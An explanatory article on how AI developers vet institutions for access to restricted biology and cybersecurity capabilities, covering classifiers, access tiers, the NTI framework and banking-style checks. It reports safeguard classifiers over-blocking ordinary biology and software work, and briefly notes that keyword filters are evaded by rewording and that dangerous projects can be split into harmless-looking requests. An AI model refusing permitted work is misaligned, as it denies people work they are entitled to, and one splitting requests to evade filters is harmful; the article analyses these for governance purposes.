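# Vetting institutions before giving them access to powerful AI capabilities

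## What vetting for access to AI is and why developers do it

Vetting is how an AI developer checks an institution before giving it capabilities that the general public does not get. The institution might be a university, a drug company, a hospital or a public agency. The developer asks who the institution is, how well it controls its laboratories and computers, and what it wants the model for. An institution that passes gets a more capable or less restricted model for its staff, usually through what the industry calls a trusted access program. The practice is only a few years old and is modeled on banking, where the duty to check customers is called "know your customer" (KYC).

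Developers vet institutions because they often cannot decide from the text of a request whether to answer it. Suppose a virologist asks a model why a virus will not grow in culture. Someone trying to make a weapon from the same virus may have the same problem and ask about it in the same words. A developer that looks only at the text must either answer both people, which might help one of them make a weapon, or refuse both, which withholds help from vaccine researchers, who are surely the far larger group. Vetting lets the developer also consider who is asking.

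### Dual-use capability

A dual-use capability is an AI model's ability to do something that people can use both for legitimate work and to cause serious harm. Examples include troubleshooting virology experiments and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

In biology, many kinds of legitimate work overlap with dangerous work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. It also mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Biological design software can also be used for both good and harm. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023)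 observes that a protein-folding model useful for designing drugs can also help someone get a dangerous DNA order past screening software. It also cites a chemistry experiment in which a generative model paired with a toxicity predictor rediscovered known nerve agents and suggested new compounds with similar predicted toxicity.

Developers vet institutions because they worry that models could give dangerous "uplift", meaning help that a person could not find elsewhere. Anthropic judged that Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. At the launch, Anthropic described a test in which its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus. The models beat specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. This skill could help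 researchers improve gene therapies, which use the virus as a delivery vehicle, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Moulange and colleagues expected misuse of such skills to come first from well-resourced and technically competent people, such as those in state weapons programs or existing research facilities. That would make vetting harder, because a real research institute can produce convincing paperwork.

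*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI, found that developers and policymakers have not set clear and consistently applied boundaries around the riskiest capabilities. Each developer therefore decides for itself which capabilities to guard.

### Safeguard classifiers and their mistakes

The usual first defense is a safeguard classifier, a separate, smaller model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks or reroutes those in dangerous subject areas. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5. If a prompt touched a guarded subject, either a weaker model answered instead or the user got a refusal.

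At launch, flagged questions went to Claude Opus 4.8. By November 2026, flagged biology questions went to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity questions still went to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current version. Rerouting is softer than refusal because ordinary users still get a decent answer, but it gives attackers less help than the strongest model could have given.

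Classifiers flag some harmless requests (false positives) and miss some harmful ones (false negatives). For a classifier of a given quality, a developer can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. Anthropic chose to accept many false positives, and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

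Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes the many people who never mention biology, so the rate could be much higher for biologists. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes one example. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data, and he wanted Fable's help rewriting it from the programming language C++ into Rust. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already converted several of the lab's other programs fairly smoothly, mostly with help from earlier Opus models. The task was entirely software engineering, but the biological vocabulary in the description was presumably enough to trigger the classifier.

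In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate guarded content from allowed content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It got feedback from internal and external experts, built new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research requests. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

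It is somewhat unclear what that number measures. The August post applied it to all biology-related fallbacks, but the following month *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, applied it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the broader version is right, dual-use requests made up at most about 15% of what the old classifier stopped, because the new one still stops them. That limit doesn't follow from the narrower version. Either way, the new classifier mainly helped people asking about their lab results or homework.

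Professional biologists gained much less, and further tuning will not help them much. Anthropic places requests on a spectrum that runs from clearly benign, through a safety margin of very probably benign requests, to dual-use and then clearly harmful. The August update let through much of the safety margin. Moving the boundary further would let through dual-use requests, a category that includes both virologists' and attackers' questions. When the classifier blocks a virologist's dual-use request, it is following its rules, which block such requests from everyone. Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, and said it meant to close the gap through trusted access.

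### One model sold as two products

Anthropic sells one model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Both have the same weights (the numbers that training produces), according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organizations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

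Mythos customers do not pay more than Fable customers. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), the same as for Fable. On most work, Mythos customers do not get better results either. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The earlier 5.1 models differed more on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, where Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%.

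So what an institution gains by passing the checks is mainly the removal of blocks, and only of some blocks. A life scientist's version of Mythos 5.1, for example, came with safeguards suited to professional biology research while Anthropic left all the others in place. (Other developers divide up access differently, and most current programs have more than one access tier.)

Selling one model in this way is cheap and flexible, because the developer can change a customer's permissions without training anything new. It also makes safety depend heavily on the vetting decision. Both products have the dangerous ability, and a classifier keeps the public from using it. The developer deliberately relaxes that classifier for Mythos customers, so the remaining safeguards are the model's trained tendency to refuse malicious requests, the monitoring that follows approval, and the judgment that the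 customer was safe to approve.

### What banks do

Banks have made judgments of this kind for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives the fullest comparison with AI. In the United States, banks' know-your-customer duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act, and fall into roughly four parts.

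The bank must first identify the customer. For a company, this includes finding the beneficial owners, whom the US Treasury defines as anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. The bank then does due diligence to assess how much risk the customer poses. If the customer looks risky, the bank does enhanced due diligence, asking more questions and requiring more evidence. The bank must also monitor the customer for as long as the relationship lasts and report suspicious activity to the government.

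This system has a mixed record. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began splitting their money across days and accounts to stay below the limit. This practice, called structuring, later became a crime. Shell companies remain a problem. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, and that institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion.

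### What carries over to AI and what does not

Developers can identify institutions in almost the same way that banks do. A university or drug company already has its registration papers and the names of its directors ready because its bank has asked for them, and a developer can check them against the same registries and sanctions lists. Due diligence takes the same form, but a developer asks about laboratories, computer security and research plans rather than where the money comes from. The equivalent of enhanced due diligence is asking more of institutions that want more dangerous capabilities.

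The analogy with banking is weakest for monitoring. Bank transactions have an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient. Decades of prosecutions have taught banks which patterns are associated with laundering, and a computer can easily apply a rule such as the $10,000 threshold. AI developers have to judge text, where no number marks a question about viral growth as suspicious, and good scientists can be expected to ask unusual questions. Structuring does carry over, because a person can break a dangerous project into questions that each look unremarkable. Anthropic gave attacks spread across many requests as one reason for requiring that it keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days.

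A bank that becomes suspicious can often stop a payment or freeze an account with the money still in it. A developer can close an account in seconds, but it cannot take back an answer that someone has already read. This is a reason for developers to put more of their effort into checks before approval than a bank would.

Banks also have outside institutions supporting their checks. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network regulates and investigates, the Financial Action Task Force sets international standards, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. AI developers have no comparable system. They have mostly designed their own vetting, though governments have begun to restrict some models directly. The experience of banks before 1985 gives little reason to trust customer checks that nobody enforces. However, AI developers have strong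 reasons of their own to avoid being the company whose model helped with an attack, and it is not clear that banks ever had an equally strong incentive.

### How the practice reached AI, 2022 to 2025

The idea of developers controlling access to their models predates the current programs. In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets people use it through an interface with limits, instead of publishing it for download. This makes vetting possible because the developer can withdraw access, which it can't do once others have copied the model. The developer still has to decide who should get access.

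KYC entered the discussion as a check on people who train models. In October 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require KYC by compute providers, the companies that rent out the large amounts of computing power that training needs. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting their advanced chips, and a Chinese military supplier barred from buying such chips could use them remotely. Under the proposal, a customer whose project approached a set amount of computation would have to show proof of incorporation, name its directors and beneficial owners, and outline its purpose. The provider would report customers that matched a government high-risk profile.

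Egan and Heim acknowledged that the last item, purpose, would be hard to check. Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data, and some have built services that make looking technically impossible. Egan and Heim suggested relying on outward signs, such as how many chips a customer uses and how the chips are connected. A model developer can check purpose more easily than a cloud company because it can read what its customers ask, unless it has promised not to store any of it.

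In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with a similar aim. It would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

Checks on computing power can miss biological models that take little compute to train. Moulange and colleagues calculated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, would cost about $10,000 in rented chips, far below any threshold meant for the largest models, and concluded that controlling compute would not work for most biological design tools. They listed 25 other measures and picked out seven as especially promising, including structured access and KYC. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) included similar measures in its list of biosecurity practices that developers of the largest models might report on: collecting KYC information from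 users who seek certain dual-use biology capabilities, and giving each user no more access than the work requires.

Developers were vetting users by 2025. In a summary of its safeguards from about May 2025, Anthropic said it gave some users access to models without classifier restrictions on their output. Its staff vetted these users manually, checking whether their organization was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies, and how it protected information.

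OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a program for biology the same year, called the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It was open to select institutions that already had a service agreement with the company, which could request an application through their account representative. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could considerably hinder some researchers doing beneficial work. Before granting access, it considered "a range of governance and safety indicators", including biosafety controls, security controls and the intended use. Biosafety controls protect against accidents, such as a laboratory infection or an unintended release.

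Approved institutions got more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The models still blocked anything associated with weaponization or other acute risks, the ordinary usage policies still applied, and OpenAI said it would keep monitoring for abuse. The program's public description lists the factors OpenAI considers but doesn't set a minimum for any of them.

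## Deciding which capabilities to restrict and how many access tiers to offer

Before a developer can vet anyone, it has to decide which capabilities to offer everyone, which to offer only vetted customers, and which to withhold from all customers, however reputable. If it wants several access tiers, it has to divide the second group further.

### Where the lines are now

In cybersecurity, Anthropic puts the lower line roughly between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Since the release of Fable 5.1 in September 2026, anyone has been able to use the public model to look for vulnerabilities in software, but not to write exploits for them. Anyone can also use it to review code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative and says they block most cyber work.

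The boundary between allowed and restricted uses has moved over time. Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than the previous safeguards, and attributed this partly to its decision to allow vulnerability discovery. Some of the improvement therefore came from restricting fewer uses rather than from a more accurate classifier.

The lower line in biology is much stricter. After the August 2026 update, Fable 5 could help clinicians with their work, but it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic noted that several governments probably run offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. Biological threats are probably also harder for defenders to respond to. A company can often patch a software flaw within days of learning about it, whereas a new vaccine takes far longer.

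For cybersecurity, Anthropic also publishes the upper line. Its help page for vetted security customers, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, lists activities that it prohibits at every level of access:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic
- physical-world damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

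Defenders rarely need any of these, although some companies run denial-of-service attacks on their own websites to see whether they stay up. However, most of the list describes uses of a skill rather than the skill itself. An exploit that a tester writes for a client may be the same code that an extortionist would use. A classifier can catch the extortion note but may be unable to tell the two exploits apart. In such cases, the upper line works more like a contract term than a technical barrier.

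The developer must also decide which of its models to restrict, and guarding only the strongest would be a mistake. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The gap was larger on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities (89.6% against 81.3%), but Opus still did well. This is presumably why Anthropic also puts cyber safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, and why vetted customers get adjusted versions of all three.

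### The NTI framework

The companies have drawn these lines mostly by their own judgment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a more general method in January 2026. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out who should get access to which tools. It defines a biological AI tool as one trained on biological data to produce predictions, insights or designs related to biology, and is meant more for specialized scientific models than for chatbots.

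The framework has two principles: access should depend on how risky the tool is, and developers should balance security against fair access for legitimate scientists. Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels. For each level, they say who should be able to download the full model and who should be able to use it through an API (application programming interface). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

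| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers protein or genome sequences from many domains of life, but nobody has validated it experimentally | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of adeno-associated virus that evade existing immunity, and probably would not work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
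| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experimental data on what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To place a tool, a developer first asks whether someone could use it in any of a list of misuse scenarios. Carter and Butchello give scenarios for eight types of tool, adapted from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe. In one scenario, someone uses a tool that predicts the properties of pathogens to find features that would make a pathogen more virulent.

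The developer then considers three further risk factors. A tool is more worrying if its developers used new experimental data, because a lack of data is a major bottleneck for pathogen-related tools. It is also more worrying if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Breadth alone seems to matter little, though, since the level 2 example is highly general, while the level 3 example handles a single virus but does something much closer to a plausible misuse.

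In the two access columns, hosting the model behind an API lowers the requirement by one step. This follows the logic of structured access, since a developer who hosts the model can monitor how people use it and keep in place safeguards that a customer with the full model could remove. Hosting also helps scientists who lack the computers or programming skill to run the model themselves, so the safer option can reach more people.

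Withholding only part of a model may not achieve much. A model consists of code, training data and weights, and anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent. Carter and Butchello think that publishing the code and data while withholding the weights can still work if training is prohibitively expensive. Many biological models, such as RoseTTAFold, are not that expensive to train.

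Some developers already separate hosted access from full access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 through an API, but gives the weights only to users who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through an API and openly publishes a smaller version for academic research. Both companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves, so these arrangements are not purely biosecurity policy.

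The checks become stricter with each category of user. Roughly, the developer first checks contact details and affiliation, then identity and a link to the scientific community, and for the strictest category the project itself. A licence for a level 2 tool could let users share it with other identifiable, legitimate users, but a licence for a level 3 or 4 tool should forbid any further sharing.

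### How NTI produced the framework and what it leaves undefined

The framework is based on expert opinion. Carter and Butchello began with six interviews with developers and funders who had restricted access to biological tools or data, or had considered doing so. They then interviewed 15 more people about an early version and discussed a full draft at an online workshop in September 2025. This is a sensible way to find out what developers would accept, but it provides little evidence on whether the tiers would stop anyone, because nobody tested that.

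The largest gap is in the risk levels, which have examples but no thresholds. A tool with one of the risk factors "may warrant" a higher level, and the developer has to decide whether it does. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the field has no established best practice for assigning levels, and that assessing risk well requires knowing how weapons programs work and where they get stuck, which many developers don't know. In their case studies, developers had often judged the risk ad hoc. Two careful labs could therefore put the same tool at different levels, and users would presumably go to the more lenient lab.

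The framework also lets some users have the tool at every level. Even at level 4, a user with a suitable project can receive the full model under a licence that forbids sharing it. A licence is weak protection against someone who intends to build a weapon. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could instead let such users work with the weights inside a protected system that prevents downloading. This seems clearly better at level 4, but they leave it optional. They also leave open what extra oversight a tool would need if it controlled laboratory robots.

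It is unclear how to apply the levels to a general model such as Claude or GPT. Carter and Butchello rate a tool as a whole, but a general model can have capabilities at both level 1 and level 4. In the adeno-associated virus test from the Fable 5 launch, general models beat specialized ones at a skill fairly close to the level 3 example. To follow the framework for a general model, a company would have to rate each capability separately and use classifiers to enforce the ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI more or less do this, although they have not published ratings.

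Academic scientists may also have little reason to take part. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that promotion committees reward publications, open code and open weights. It took years to persuade the committees to value open-source software at all, and most would not yet credit a scientist for a restricted release. Restricting a model also means paying to host and maintain it. The commentary says that most of the latest model development happens in academic labs. If that is right, the framework will have the least effect on the developers it most needs to reach. Carter and Butchello partly anticipate the cost problem, and ask funders to provide cheap computing for developers who manage access properly.

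### Restricting data instead of models

In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* that scientists restrict some of the data used to train biological models. Their proposal sorts datasets into five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, by how much the data could contribute to worrying AI capabilities. The levels are based on the biosafety levels that laboratories already use, and each adds its controls to those of the levels below.

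The proposal depends on models needing such data, and there is some evidence that they do. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a version of ESM3 trained without viral proteins did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2, a model of genome sequences, showed a similar weakness after its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data.

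The controls would apply to new virology data, especially experimental results that connect a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads, how sick it makes people or how well it evades immunity. Most biological data would stay open. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that scientists could accept these controls because they already work under similar rules for health records, for example in the American *All of Us* research program and the British OpenSAFELY system.

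An important advantage of restricting data over vetting a model's users is that it also works for open-weight models, which anyone can run outside the developer's control. If nobody can train a dangerous capability into a model, it doesn't matter who downloads it. But restricting data can't help with data that is already public, which is presumably why the proposal concentrates on new data. It also works badly in an outbreak, when scientists need to share this kind of data quickly and widely, a problem Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge.

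The two proposals are reasonably compatible, but the NTI framework is more relevant to a company that has already trained a capable general model, because the company's remaining decision is who can use it.

### OpenAI's tiers for biology

Since its 2025 program for life scientists, OpenAI has moved to at least three levels of vetted access in biology. The lowest level lets vetted organizations use its mainline models, the general models available to other customers, for biological work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists a wide range of acceptable purposes, including vaccine and drug development, public health, data analysis, supervised teaching, regulatory work and due diligence on life-science companies. A customer may use the access only for the activities in its approved application.

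Organizations that need more can apply for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models that OpenAI built for life-science research. It has two tiers, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes:

- Rosalind Discovery is for everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It uses the Rosalind 5.5 model with its own set of safeguards.
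- Rosalind Research is for "frontier biological work". It includes a Research version of GPT-5.5 Rosalind and the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI gives to a limited set of approved organizations.

OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, even though Research customers have the more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may check Research customers more thoroughly before approval and so feel less need to watch them. Or close monitoring might constantly flag approved work because it looks dangerous. Either way, OpenAI is relying more on its initial judgment in the tier where a mistake would do the most harm.

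An organization approved for Discovery needs a further review to use Research. Approval also does not carry over between products, so an organization that can use GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT needs separate approval for the API. API approval for one Rosalind model does not by itself include GPT-6 Rosalind Research. A university's approval does not extend to all its departments and labs. Labs at American universities can apply through a separate academic plan, but that plan does not include API access.

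Both Rosalind tiers cover internal work only, so a customer cannot build GPT-Rosalind into a product for outsiders or let them use it in any other way. Without this rule, one approved company could give thousands of people access to the model without OpenAI ever having checked them.

### Anthropic's tiers for biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. The company reportedly offers standard grants, which cover a team and must be renewed every year, and high-risk grants, which cover a single project and must be renewed every six months. If so, this division resembles the NTI framework's distinction between users with a general reason to use a tool and users with a specific project that requires it.

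Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. A separate program, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos to organizations that secure the most critical software. The Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers, which all include Mythos but differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

Defense Access covers the work of protecting systems: responding to incidents, analyzing malware, writing rules that detect attacks, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Organizations and individuals can both apply, including independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and people who hunt bugs for rewards. The tier has no default limit on the number of users, though an individual's access covers only that person.

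Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. It adds penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in), imitation of known attackers, and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Only organizations can apply, either firms that sell such testing or companies and governments with their own testing teams. Each can have up to 75 users.

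Specialized Access allows research into the most severe techniques and authorized testing of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to transfer money. It is limited to 25 users. Operating a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most infrastructure operators. An applicant has to explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

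Each higher tier also requires stronger security from the institution. In the two upper tiers, an institution can give access only to members of the team it named in its application. Administrators count towards the user limit. If an institution using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the institution is back within the limit.

A cap like this reduces insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has an independent 0.1% chance per year of misusing their access or letting someone steal it. The yearly chance of at least one such event is then about 7% for a team of 75 and 2.5% for a team of 25. But Anthropic limits the number of users per institution, not the total. If it approved 100 full-sized red teams, 7,500 people would have access, and on the same assumption it should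 expect seven or eight events a year.

By default, all three tiers cover only work on the institution's own systems, plus independent bug hunting. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs further approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

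A red team with the highest level of cyber access is still subject to the ordinary blocks in biology. This seems right, because skill at testing banks' security is no evidence that someone can safely handle questions about viruses.

### The tiers compared

OpenAI's Rosalind tiers differ in both model and safeguards, while Anthropic's cyber tiers offer the same models with different safeguards. Anthropic's benchmark comparisons include OpenAI's cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber.

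| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: trusted access for biology | Organizations | Mainline models for approved biological work | Only the uses in the approved application |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Discovery | Organizations | Everyday research with Rosalind 5.5 | Internal use only; stricter monitoring than Research; API approved separately |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Research | Organizations, after further review | Frontier biology with the Research models | Internal use only; API approved separately; GPT-6 version for a limited set of organizations |
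| Anthropic: Life Sciences, standard grant | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards | Reportedly one team, renewed yearly |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences, high-risk grant | Life-science professionals | Reportedly higher-risk work on a single project | Reportedly renewed every six months |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default cap on users; standing prohibitions |
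| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Penetration testing, exploit development | 75 users; standing prohibitions |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations | Testing critical infrastructure, most severe techniques | 25 users; standing prohibitions |

### Few tiers or many

The main argument for several tiers is that customers need different things. With one tier, a developer has to choose a single set of blocks for all approved customers. If it sets them to suit exploit developers, every malware analyst also gets a model that writes exploits, and each analyst's account becomes worth stealing. Exploit developers can't do their work if the blocks are set for analysts instead. Anthropic faced this problem when it had a single cyber tier, and its current tiers let it give most customers the smaller set of permissions.

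With a single tier, the developer must also vet everyone to the same standard. A check strict enough for someone who tests power grids would exclude most volunteers who maintain open-source software, even though those volunteers have some of the strongest reasons to want help.

However, each extra tier makes more work for the developer and its customers. The developer needs another set of entry criteria, another set of classifier rules, and staff who can tell which applicants belong where. Customers have to guess which tier they need, and some will guess wrong and apply again. A biotech company that starts with Rosalind Discovery and later wants to use GPT-6 Rosalind Research in its own software needs a second review for the tier and an approval for the API. Each step may be reasonable, but together they could delay a project considerably.

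Developers can make delays less harmful without removing tiers. If an institution applies for an upper cyber tier and already qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic gives it the lower tier while the review continues. This is an easy improvement, and it is hard to see a good reason for any program not to copy it.

An institution can also undo the benefit of fine tiers by giving its staff access carelessly. Anthropic advises customers with several grants to keep them separate, so that people receive the next level only if their work is still blocked at the current one, and people who do no security work receive none. Administrators can assign access by role on the Enterprise plan, but on the smaller Team plan Defense Access applies to every user, including staff such as accountants at a small security company.

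A developer can also only usefully divide access as finely as its safeguards can recognize the boundaries. Analyzing malware is fairly easy to distinguish from writing a new exploit. But Red Team and Specialized Access differ largely in the target, and an exploit for a common operating system might work equally well against an office network and a power station. If the customer doesn't mention the power station, the classifier may be unable to tell which tier the request belongs to. Even where the boundary is clear, Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block vetted customers from work that their tier allows.

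Three tiers seem reasonable for cybersecurity, where large groups of customers have recognizably different jobs. The case for three is less clear in biology, where the same virologist might need help with a harmless protocol and a dangerous one on the same day. Granting access for a specific project may work better there than adding another general tier, though the developer would have to understand the project.

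Developers should probably worry most about the lowest vetted tier, Defense Access. The top tiers offer more frightening capabilities, but they have few users and heavy checks. Defense Access has lighter checks, admits individuals and has no default cap. It also lets users check whether a vulnerability is real, which can come close to writing an exploit. An attacker who needs only that has no reason to apply for a higher tier.

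## Choosing who does the vetting

Once a developer has restricted a capability, someone has to check the people who ask for it. There are four main arrangements:

- The developer vets each applicant itself.
- The applicant's own institution vouches for its people, and the developer decides only which institutions to trust.
- A shared body vets each applicant once, on behalf of many developers.
- A government vets applicants, or has to agree before a developer approves them.

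Developers can mix these approaches. Anthropic vets most of its cybersecurity customers itself, lets approved institutions choose their own users, and reviews applications for its highest cyber tier with the US government.

### Vetting by the developer

Developers do most of the vetting today, for good reasons. A developer knows what its model can do. It can usually read what customers ask, so it can compare their behavior with what they said when they applied. It can also move quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews.

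A developer can also admit whoever it thinks will do the most good. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI announced a program to sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind for groups that build defensive tools, such as software that screens DNA orders. The program is open to qualified applicants worldwide. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that works on vaccines against epidemic diseases. A government agency might well find it harder to be this open to foreigners.

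The main problem is that the developer earns money by approving applicants. Anthropic charges Mythos 5.2 customers at least $40 per million output tokens, plus a charge for input. An applicant that it turns down can still pay for Fable, so Anthropic may lose only the revenue from work that Fable blocks. Competition is probably the stronger pressure, because a security firm that one developer refuses can apply to another. Developers don't want to help a terrorist, but the revenue from an approval is fairly certain, while a disaster is unlikely in any single case and would mostly hurt other people. These incentives are likely to make checks somewhat too lax.

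A developer may also compete with its applicants. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and now runs on Mythos 5.2. A security company that wants to build its own product on Anthropic's restricted cyber capabilities needs Anthropic's approval for that product. Anthropic may never have turned down a company for being a rival, but outsiders have no way to check.

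According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), Anthropic extended Mythos in June to about 150 more organizations in 15 countries, for a total of about 200, and declined to name the new ones. Anthropic may have a good reason for withholding the names, since a published list would show hackers whose accounts to steal, but without them nobody outside the company can judge whether it chose well.

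Applicants have little recourse. An organization that fails Anthropic's cyber review can apply to Anthropic again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but Anthropic's instructions describe no appeal to anyone else. The company also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Recourse matters more as the models improve, because a penetration testing firm that cannot get a model its competitors use might lose its clients.

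Developers could fix some of this with little effort. They could publish how many applications they receive, how many they refuse and why, without naming applicants. They could also have an outside reviewer examine a sample of decisions, including approvals, because wrongful approvals, unlike wrongful refusals, won't draw complaints until something goes wrong.

### The argument of "Know Your Scientist"

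*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes the fullest case for having research institutions vouch for their own people. It is mainly about biological design tools, which produce protein or genome sequences, and begins by explaining why content filters work badly for these tools.

Each of the three kinds of filter has a different weakness. Users can get around keyword filters by choosing other words. Homology searches compare a new sequence with those of known pathogens, so they miss a design that does the same harm with an unfamiliar sequence. Functional annotation predicts what a sequence does from what biologists know about similar ones, but that knowledge has many gaps. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it will be toxic or cause disease. A developer that relies on filters therefore has to block so much that it obstructs real research, or allow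 so much that it may not notice misuse. Feldman and colleagues conclude that developers should ask not only whether the output is dangerous but also whether they trust the user, as banks do.

Chatbots pose a slightly different problem because a researcher and an attacker may ask them the same question, but the case for checking users applies to both kinds of model.

The proposal has three layers. In the first, a researcher applies through their home institution, which confirms who they are, what their job is and that the proposed use is legitimate. The company or group that hosts the tool keeps a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts. The host might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives federal research money under existing oversight rules, and has followed the rules in the past. Hosts would require a more trustworthy institution for riskier tools,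 such as a model that designs whole genomes, than for a small protein model. They would also refuse anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

A researcher without an institution, or one visiting from elsewhere, could find an institution to sponsor them. The sponsor would vet the person and the project and be responsible for overseeing both.

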